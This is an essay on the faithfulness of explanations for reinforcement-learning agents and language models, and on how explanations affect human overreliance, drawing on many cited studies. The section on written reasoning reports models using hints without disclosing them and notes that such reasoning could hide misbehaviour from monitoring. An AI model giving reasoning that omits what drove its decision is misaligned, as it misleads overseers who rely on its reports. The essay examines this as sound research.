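Most explanations take several steps to produce. A captioner describes the states, a surrogate or a sample of trajectories represents the policy, and a template or language model writes the sentence. An error at any step can carry through to that sentence.

The captioner may leave out the roof light. Even if it includes the light, the surrogate can still test the wrong feature. In every recorded state, the light is on exactly when the passenger is aboard, so a decision tree that tests the passenger's location matches the policy as well as one that tests the light. If the tree does test the right feature, the language model could still invent a purpose, such as that the taxi is hurrying because the passenger is late.

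Surrogates also make ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute some mismatches between their decision tree and the policy to the tree having no memory of earlier states. Their software withholds an explanation when the tree and the policy disagree, but a tree that tests the passenger instead of the light would pass that check every time.

Suppose that the caption is right 95% of the time, the surrogate or sample 90% and the wording 84%, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

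$$0.95\times0.90\times0.84\approx0.72$$

So more than a quarter of the explanations would contain an error, although no single step is wrong more than 16% of the time. The errors may not be independent, since a crowded scene could confuse both the captioner and the language model. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, all three steps would be right 84% of the time, and if they never overlapped, 69%. Improving the weakest step helps most. Raising the accuracy of the wording to 95% would make about 81% of explanations fully correct, compared with only about 76% for a perfect captioner.

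*ReShap* shows how many steps can separate an agent from its explanation. A neural network turns each game screen into 16 numbers, software trains a surrogate on those numbers, and a language model puts the surrogate into words. The numbers don't come with names like "a ghost is near", so a person or a program has to work out what each one means before the explanation can mention it.

### Changing the cause and watching the action

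The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the action changes. For the taxi, the tester has to move the passenger from the car back to Y while keeping the light on. The taxi still drives north, which shows that the passenger's location wasn't the cause. If the light went off too, as it would in a realistic simulator, the taxi would turn south and the false explanation would pass.

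Whoever designs this test must either suspect the light or vary every input separately. Varying every input is easy for a taxi with a handful of them and much harder for an agent that receives images. Varying inputs one at a time can also mislead when the effect of one depends on another. The taxi's destination has no effect on its route while the light is off, so a test run only before the pickup would make the destination seem irrelevant.

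How a test changes or hides the inputs also affects the result. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for comparing explanation methods, found that a method is likely to score well when both it and the metric are based on changes in the same action. A high score may therefore reflect a match between the method and the metric.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to test because it already describes the change. If the explanation is "had the passenger been waiting, the taxi would have gone south", a tester can set up that state and run the policy. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this test to small language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When asked to pick out the words that had decided their answer, the models often chose words that people agreed with, but these didn't necessarily describe the decision fully or accurately. Counterfactual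 explanations could be highly faithful, but each one needed checking, which researchers could do by giving the changed text back to the model.

Another test is to apply the explanation to a case it wasn't written for. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", but answers no when asked about penguins. A person who believed the explanation would have expected a yes. For the taxi, the useful new cases are those in which the light and the passenger predict different moves. More ordinary trips would add nothing, because both possible causes predict the same moves on them.

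Conversely, a wrong prediction of the agent's next action doesn't prove that an explanation of its current action is false. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent was about to complete its current goal, for example by clearing the rubble in front of it. Using the tree's path, GPT-4 correctly named the Rescue agents' strategy in all 20 of these cases but predicted the next action in only 8. The path contained the conditions for the current action but little about what would come afterward.

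None of these tests can settle on its own whether an explanation is true of the agent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one such assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A taxi that responds to the light and one that responds to the passenger would drive identically on every ordinary trip, so the assumption fails unless the comparison includes trips on which the light is faulty.

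### Comparing a decision with its explanation

Researchers can also compare the features that drive a decision with the features emphasized in its explanation. They first need to measure which features drove the decision, and such measurements can identify the wrong feature.

*ReShap* uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. On trips from Y to R, the taxi crosses the square above Y once going south and once going north, so without any information the chance of going north is 0.5. Learning that the passenger is aboard raises it to 1, because the light is then always on. Learning that the light is on also raises it to 1. Whichever fact comes first gets the whole increase of 0.5, and the other gets nothing. Averaged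 over the two orders,

$$\phi_{\text{passenger}}=\phi_{\text{light}}=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0)=0.25$$

So the passenger's location gets as much credit as the light, even though only the light made the taxi turn north. This happens because the calculation uses only combinations of features that occur in practice. Varying the two features separately would avoid the problem, but the network would then have to act in states that never occurred in training, such as having a passenger aboard with the light off. *ReShap* avoids such states because the network's output there might be arbitrary.

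Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, applied this kind of comparison to language models on a large scale. They gave two small Llama models multiple-choice questions, had the models explain their answers, and estimated how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation. They collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. For each explanation, they ranked the question's words by their contribution to each text and calculated

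$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between a word's two ranks. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

They estimated the contributions in two ways. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the effects. Layer Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is as the input changes from a blank to the real text. These are the scores for the larger model on one set of questions, with five explanations per answer:

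| Method | Lowest of the five | Average | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

By either method, the words that influenced an explanation were often not the ones that influenced the answer. The scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so a correct answer doesn't indicate that its explanation is faithful. Being convincing doesn't indicate that an explanation is faithful either. Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from the study, and those from the untrained models averaged 2.92 out of 3.

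Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring of every five explanations to the lowest-scoring one. For the same model and questions, the average LIME score rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the average lowest score rose from 0.050 to 0.079. The paper correctly reports the second change as a 57.2% improvement, but the percentage makes a small gain sound large. With a model from another family, the lowest score barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Training the Llama model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average score to 0.107.

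A bigger problem is that the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with the other method. LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often. If the methods disagree this much, a better score on the one used in training is weak evidence that the model's explanations have become more faithful.

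Explaining a reinforcement learning policy adds a complication, because the policy and the language model that describes it are different systems with different inputs. A developer could estimate which features drove the policy's action and check whether the explanation mentions them. Summaries of a whole policy are harder to check this way, because a sentence like "It explores cautiously" doesn't refer to any particular feature that someone could change. Admoni observes that the more abstract and fluent an explanation is, the harder it is to tell whether it reflects the agent's behaviour.

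### When an explanation is faithful enough

Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations may not represent how the agent decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful it must be depends on its purpose and audience. People explain the behaviour of other people and pets with rough mental models, and still plan successfully around that behaviour.

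Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar position by a different argument. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so critics will always be able to find some input on which the explanation fails. They therefore want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for a particular task or region of inputs.

The reply works for a passenger who only wants to know where the taxi will go next. "It goes north because the passenger is aboard" is good enough for that while the roof light works, and a wrong prediction would do the passenger little harm. But the reply fails for a mechanic trying to find out why the taxi drove off empty. The explanation points to the equipment that detects passengers, and the mechanic could replace all of it without fixing the fault. The reply also fails when conditions change, for example if the company moves the policy to cars without roof lights.

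It also fails when someone's rights depend on the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

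"Faithful enough" is therefore a claim about a particular use, and somebody has to test it for that use. For the taxi, the explainer could add that the description matched the taxi's moves on all recorded trips, but that nobody has tested it with a faulty light. This would make the explanation longer, but the mechanic would know where to look.

### HEX-RL: an agent that explains itself

One way to avoid errors from a surrogate is to build the explanation into the agent. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) did this in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* with HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventure games, where the player reads descriptions of places and objects and types commands such as "take egg".

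HEX-RL chooses and explains an action in four steps:

1. A language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "What am I carrying?"
2. The agent stores the answers as simple facts in a graph, such as that the egg is in the nest or that the player has a lamp.
3. The policy network gives each fact an attention weight, which controls how much the fact contributes to the choice of action.
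4. A template turns the facts with the highest weights into a sentence.

These facts are part of the policy's input. In Ehsan and colleagues' Frogger method, by contrast, the network that generated the explanations had no access to the policy. HEX-RL also performed about as well as similar agents that don't generate explanations, averaging 28.2% of the maximum score over nine games, against 30.8% for the best of those agents.

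However, an input with a high attention weight isn't necessarily the reason for an action. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking, and they cite work that casts doubt on attention in particular. A tester could delete the highlighted fact from HEX-RL's graph and see whether the agent chose a different command. The explanations can also contain too little information to help. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, its explanation is "egg is interactable", but many objects it leaves alone are presumably interactable too.

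To give reasons that span many steps, HEX-RL searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that regularly depend on each other. It can then explain taking the egg by the later command to open it. A language model trained on games played by people filters the candidates, keeping those that a human player would be likely to follow up. The researchers expected this to produce more natural explanations. It may well do so, but it favours human-like reasons even if the agent's own behaviour had another cause. The game also requires the player to take the egg before opening it, and the agent may have learned to take it for some other reason.

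Peng and colleagues had 40 people compare the graph-based explanations with phrases that another attention mechanism had selected from the game's text. People preferred the graph-based explanations for confidence in the agent's choice, human-likeness and understandability, which are all measures of plausibility. Ratings for understandability and human-likeness were closely correlated (0.89), so people may have felt they understood the agent largely because it sounded like a person.

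The errors the researchers describe have the same causes as those in other systems. Sometimes the language model extracted a wrong fact, and sometimes the reason for an action was a kind of fact that the graph doesn't store. The longer explanations failed most often in games where many paths lead to the same result.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Language-model agents can explain themselves in much more detail. Many write out their reasoning before they act. Developers train them by reinforcement learning and often reward the final result, which doesn't require the reasoning to include everything that influenced the action. If developers also reward reasoning that reads well, they may make it more plausible without making it more faithful.

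Researchers can test written reasoning by changing a possible cause, as with the taxi's light. They add a hint to a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them. The reasoning in these cases might omit the factor that decided the answer even if every statement in it is true.

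*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models' explanations are still often unfaithful to their decisions, and that standard training generally doesn't make the two consistent. It addresses this with further reinforcement learning, which in one version changes the model's explanations so that they better predict what it already does. For example, the model might state a rule for handling risky requests, and training would bring the rule closer to how it actually handles them.

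The method trains a model's self-reports to predict its behavior, and the paper describes the results as more faithful. But the explanation of the taxi's turn also predicted every move. The method should make a model's stated rules more useful for predicting how it will respond to similar requests, but finding out why it responds that way would need a separate test.

Developers may also use a model's explanations to look for signs of misbehaviour, as *Self-CTRL* points out. Reasoning that omits what influenced the model could hide those signs.

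Even when agents write a lot, people may struggle to find the part that explains an action. If a group of agents exchanged 72,000 messages while working on a task, someone who spent ten seconds on each would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all.

A language model could sum up the messages in one sentence, such as "The agents were mainly trying to work out how the task was scored." A reader could understand that in a few seconds but would have to go back to the messages to check it. The summary might leave out the message that mattered or attribute a motive to the agents that the messages don't support.

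## Whether minimal effort is the right goal

The best argument for minimal effort is that attention is scarce, and an explanation doesn't help users who don't finish it. An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to take over from an agent, and a passenger may not want to read anything.

The objection to minimizing effort is that users can accept an easy explanation just as easily when the agent is wrong. Suppose the roof light sticks on, and the taxi on the square above Y drives north, away from the passenger waiting at Y. The explanation "It is going north to get around a wall" takes two seconds to read and sounds reasonable, but it is false. The map would show that no wall is in the way, but a reader who is satisfied with the explanation has no reason to check the map.

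*Overreliance* means accepting an automated system's answer when it is wrong. It often comes from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this tendency persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The main experiments on whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance used simulated advisers and single decisions rather than reinforcement learning agents.

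### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates, so its advice was wrong.

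Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. For comparison, some people worked without the AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

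| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The explanations did little to protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw its explanation immediately almost never did. Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy across all meals. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people got roughly 72% of meals right with the immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. So forcing probably made people reject some good advice too.

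Buçinca and colleagues report that people did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. They base this on correlations between ratings and performance, which could also arise because people who trust an AI follow it more, whatever the design. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations, but ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly. People may therefore dislike and distrust forcing less than the paper suggests.

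The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. The rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove, so how unequal the benefit is depends on the part of the task.

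### Making the answer cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone, and will often accept it if checking takes as much work as doing the task. On this view, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking easier.

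They ran five studies with 731 people in total, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the mistake.

The highlighted route substantially reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. The estimated effect in the largest mazes is 1.74, presumably in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong exit almost six times higher without the route. This fits the theory, because following a highlighted line saves far more work in a large maze than in a small one.

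Other participants received the route in words, as a list such as "left, up, right". They overrelied about as much as people who had no explanation, and in the medium and large mazes they overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted route. This counts against the assumption that natural language takes the least effort, but a list of moves is a very poor use of language. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test sentences that gave a reason or summarised the route.

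People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In another test, participants chose between a fixed payment for working without an explanation and a smaller payment for working with one. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route than for the written one.

Overreliance fell to 0% with a version that turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, although only 15 people used this version and each saw about three wrong answers. The color change depended on software that could detect the illegal move. A designer with such software could have corrected the AI's answer, so that people didn't have to check it. For most agents, nobody has a test that identifies where a decision goes wrong.

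Some explanations of agents make checking easy in the same way. If the taxi's planned route appears on the map, a passenger can see whether it reaches Y and whether there is a wall in the way. It is much harder to check a claim that a treatment will give the best results over several years. Even an easy check may confirm only that the action was good, not that the explanation gave the real reason. Explanations reduce overreliance under certain conditions, and *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, questions how often those conditions hold in practice.

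Later work gives mixed support to both approaches. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of clinical decision support that identified verification effort as one factor in automation bias, which fits the maze results. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time or become a formality. They can also make people more attached to a mistaken first opinion, especially when a design requires them to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

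### When a longer explanation is worth reading

Whether more effort is worthwhile depends on how often the agent errs and what a missed error costs. Suppose explanation A takes 5 seconds to read and exposes 20% of the agent's errors, while explanation B takes 40 seconds and exposes 80%. A missed error costs 600 seconds. If the agent errs in a share p of its decisions, the expected costs per decision, in seconds, are

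$$C_A=5+0.8\times600p=5+480p$$

$$C_B=40+0.2\times600p=40+120p$$

The two are equal when p = 35/360, or about 9.7%. Above that error rate, B has the lower expected total time, although it takes eight times as long to read. The expected total time for reading nothing is 600p, which is the lowest of the three when p is below about 4.2%.

| Error rate | Read nothing | Read A | Read B |
|---|---|---|---|
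| 1% | 6 | 9.8 | 41.2 |
| 5% | 30 | 29 | 46 |
| 10% | 60 | 53 | 52 |
| 20% | 120 | 101 | 64 |

So the quick explanation is the best choice only for error rates between about 4% and 10%. The range shifts with the stakes. If a missed error costs L seconds, B is better than A once

$$p>\frac{40-5}{(0.8-0.2)L}\approx\frac{58}{L}$$

If a missed error wastes an hour, the threshold is about 1.6%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which a reader rejects a correct action. In the meal experiment, losses from rejecting good advice seem to have cancelled most of what people gained by resisting bad advice.

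The example suggests that the goal should instead be to minimise the effort of reaching a correct judgement. This goal counts the time a person spends checking as well as reading, so it would favour the highlighted maze route over a shorter explanation that nobody could check. It still needs a penalty for errors. If an agent is right 99% of the time, someone who accepts everything it does reaches a correct judgement 99% of the time with no effort, and the remaining 1% could include the crashes.

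Someone also has to define what counts as a correct judgement. For the taxi, a program can calculate the best move in every state. Doctors may not know for years, if ever, whether a drug recommendation was right. A mechanic would need to judge the cause correctly as well as the action.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, come close to optimising this revised goal directly. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions, but the explanations are not about a reinforcement learning agent. People judge whether a human or an AI wrote a short social media post, and the explanations are hints that begin "Look for" and give no verdict.

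The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw posts with hints written by leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a simulator on these decisions to predict how people would answer after reading a given post and set of hints. It correctly predicted 71.0% of individual answers on posts that weren't in its training data. An otherwise similar simulator that was given only the posts predicted 60.8%, so the hints affected what people decided.

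They then trained a model to write better hints, using the simulator in place of people. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its original version, the objective for each set of hints is

$$\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}-0.001\times\text{length}$$

where q is the simulator's predicted chance of a correct human decision and length is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The objective sets an exchange rate between correctness and length. Another 100 tokens cost 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise q from, say, 60% to at least 66%.

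In a new experiment with 693 people, those who read these hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The researchers compared this with three other ways of training the hints:

| What the training rewarded | People's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by a simulator based on a language model's answers | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 54.6% |
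| Hints that another language model preferred | 51.0% |

Training on preferences left people barely better than chance. For posts written by AI, the model judging the hints chose ones suggesting a human author 83.6% of the time. A developer who trained explanations of an agent on a similar model's choices could therefore end up with text that reads well but doesn't help.

It is less clear how the best hints worked. The researchers acknowledge that a hint can imply an answer, for example by pointing to "neatly balanced" phrases when the author is an AI. Training may have taught the model to signal its verdict more clearly rather than to help people spot the evidence. In that case, people would be relying on the model less obviously, and its hints would mislead them whenever it was wrong. Shu and colleagues don't report separate results for posts the model got wrong, and no group judged the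 posts without hints.

People were also less accurate than the software. A model from one of the comparison methods gave the right verdict 85.7% of the time, so people who accepted its verdicts would probably have done better than people who read the best hints and decided for themselves. Helping people judge for themselves is more valuable when they have information the software lacks, or when they are accountable for the decision.

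### Letting users choose their effort

An explanation can come in layers, with a short answer first and evidence on request, so a designer doesn't have to choose one length for everyone. For the taxi, the short answer might be "It is going north to get around a wall." A click could show the planned route beside the alternative, and another could open recorded trips through the same square, including trips where the taxi did something else. ASQ-IT already lets users search for recorded behaviour, and *TalkToAgent* accepts typed questions.

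Layers save effort only if people open them at the right time. In the earlier example, suppose the agent errs in 5% of its decisions and everyone reads A. Software marks 10% of the decisions as doubtful, and readers open B for those. If the marked decisions contain half the errors, and readers using B catch every error they would catch with A, the expected effort is 24 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for A alone and 46 for B alone. But if people open B for a random 10% of decisions, the expected effort rises to 31 seconds, more than for A alone and slightly more than for reading nothing.

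People are unlikely to choose well without help, since they may feel confident in explanations they have misunderstood. Software could mark decisions made in unfamiliar states, or those where a surrogate's output differs from the policy's. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the final decision. This approach depends on reliable warnings, and readers may be even more likely to miss an unmarked error if they take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

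The order of the layers also matters. One of the forcing designs in the meal experiment hid both the suggestion and the explanation until people asked for them, which gave them a reason to think about the meal first. A layered explanation normally gives its conclusion immediately and hides only the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative called Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the taxi, it might list reasons to go north and reasons to go south. This takes the reader more effort, but there is no ready-made answer to accept.

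Interacting with an explanation is not enough to make people careful. *Beyond Recommendations* cites a study in which interactive explanations did not reduce overreliance. They may be more useful when the user wants to change the agent's behaviour, because the user can then see whether the change worked.

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) presents such a tool for an agent that plays a version of Super Mario Bros. The user pauses the game and asks why the agent took one action or didn't take another. The answer follows a template that gives the agent's immediate goal, the danger, two relevant features of the state and a comparison with the other action. The user can then edit the explanation with menus, choosing different features, a better action or a new goal. The software trains the agent on a small practice area that fits the edited explanation and updates its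 policy in matching states, usually within 30 seconds.

Thirteen non-experts in reinforcement learning used the tool to repair three faults. Twelve got the agent through the level, and fixing the faults took 24.67 minutes on average. Eight said they had made all the changes they wanted. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether people needed the explanations or could have done as well with only the game replay and the menus.

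One of the faults shows that an explanation can be wrong about the world and still help. The agent kept running into an enemy, and its explanation was "it is certain that it's safe performing action RunRight". Users had just watched the agent die, so they learned from the explanation that the agent had misjudged the danger. Anyone relying on the explanation alone would have expected the agent to survive. Repairing the fault doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation was faithful, however, because the new training can replace the bad action whatever caused it.

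### A passenger, a doctor and a developer

A taxi passenger usually has little to gain from a detailed explanation. If a wrong turn adds a minute to the trip, A in the earlier example is worth reading only if the taxi errs in more than 42% of its decisions, and B is better than A only if it errs in more than 97%. One sentence about where the taxi is going, a way to stop it, and a record of how often it fails would help the passenger more. The company has to do the safety testing before the trip because the passenger can't do it during the ride.

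A developer's calculation is very different, because a fault can repeat on every trip. If a missed fault costs 600 seconds on each of 1,000 trips, B becomes the better choice at an error rate of about 0.01%. Even then, a short explanation can help a developer decide where to start looking.

A doctor using an agent that recommends treatments has less time than the developer and more responsibility than the passenger. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice, so expertise is not enough protection. Doctors can also miss problems because the system raised no alert, and explanations attached to recommendations don't help when the system makes no recommendation.

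Doctors would preserve their independent judgement by deciding on a treatment before seeing the agent's choice, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* considers preserving that judgement an essential design requirement. Doing this for every prescription would take time, and *Who Does What?* cites evidence that forcing designs can worsen automation bias and contribute to "alert fatigue" among physicians. A hospital could reserve the extra step for treatments that are risky or hard to reverse. For the rest, the explanation could link each fact to the patient's record so the doctor could check it in seconds. The doctor could catch a wrong test result this way, but not a wrong prediction about the patient's health over the next five years.

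Someone with 10 seconds to take the wheel can't use a 40-second explanation, however many errors it would expose. Operators with so little time may have to put in the effort beforehand. They could study a global explanation and practise on recorded failures, then rely on a brief warning during the run. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training can help. The academy also selects its students, so training may not explain the whole difference.
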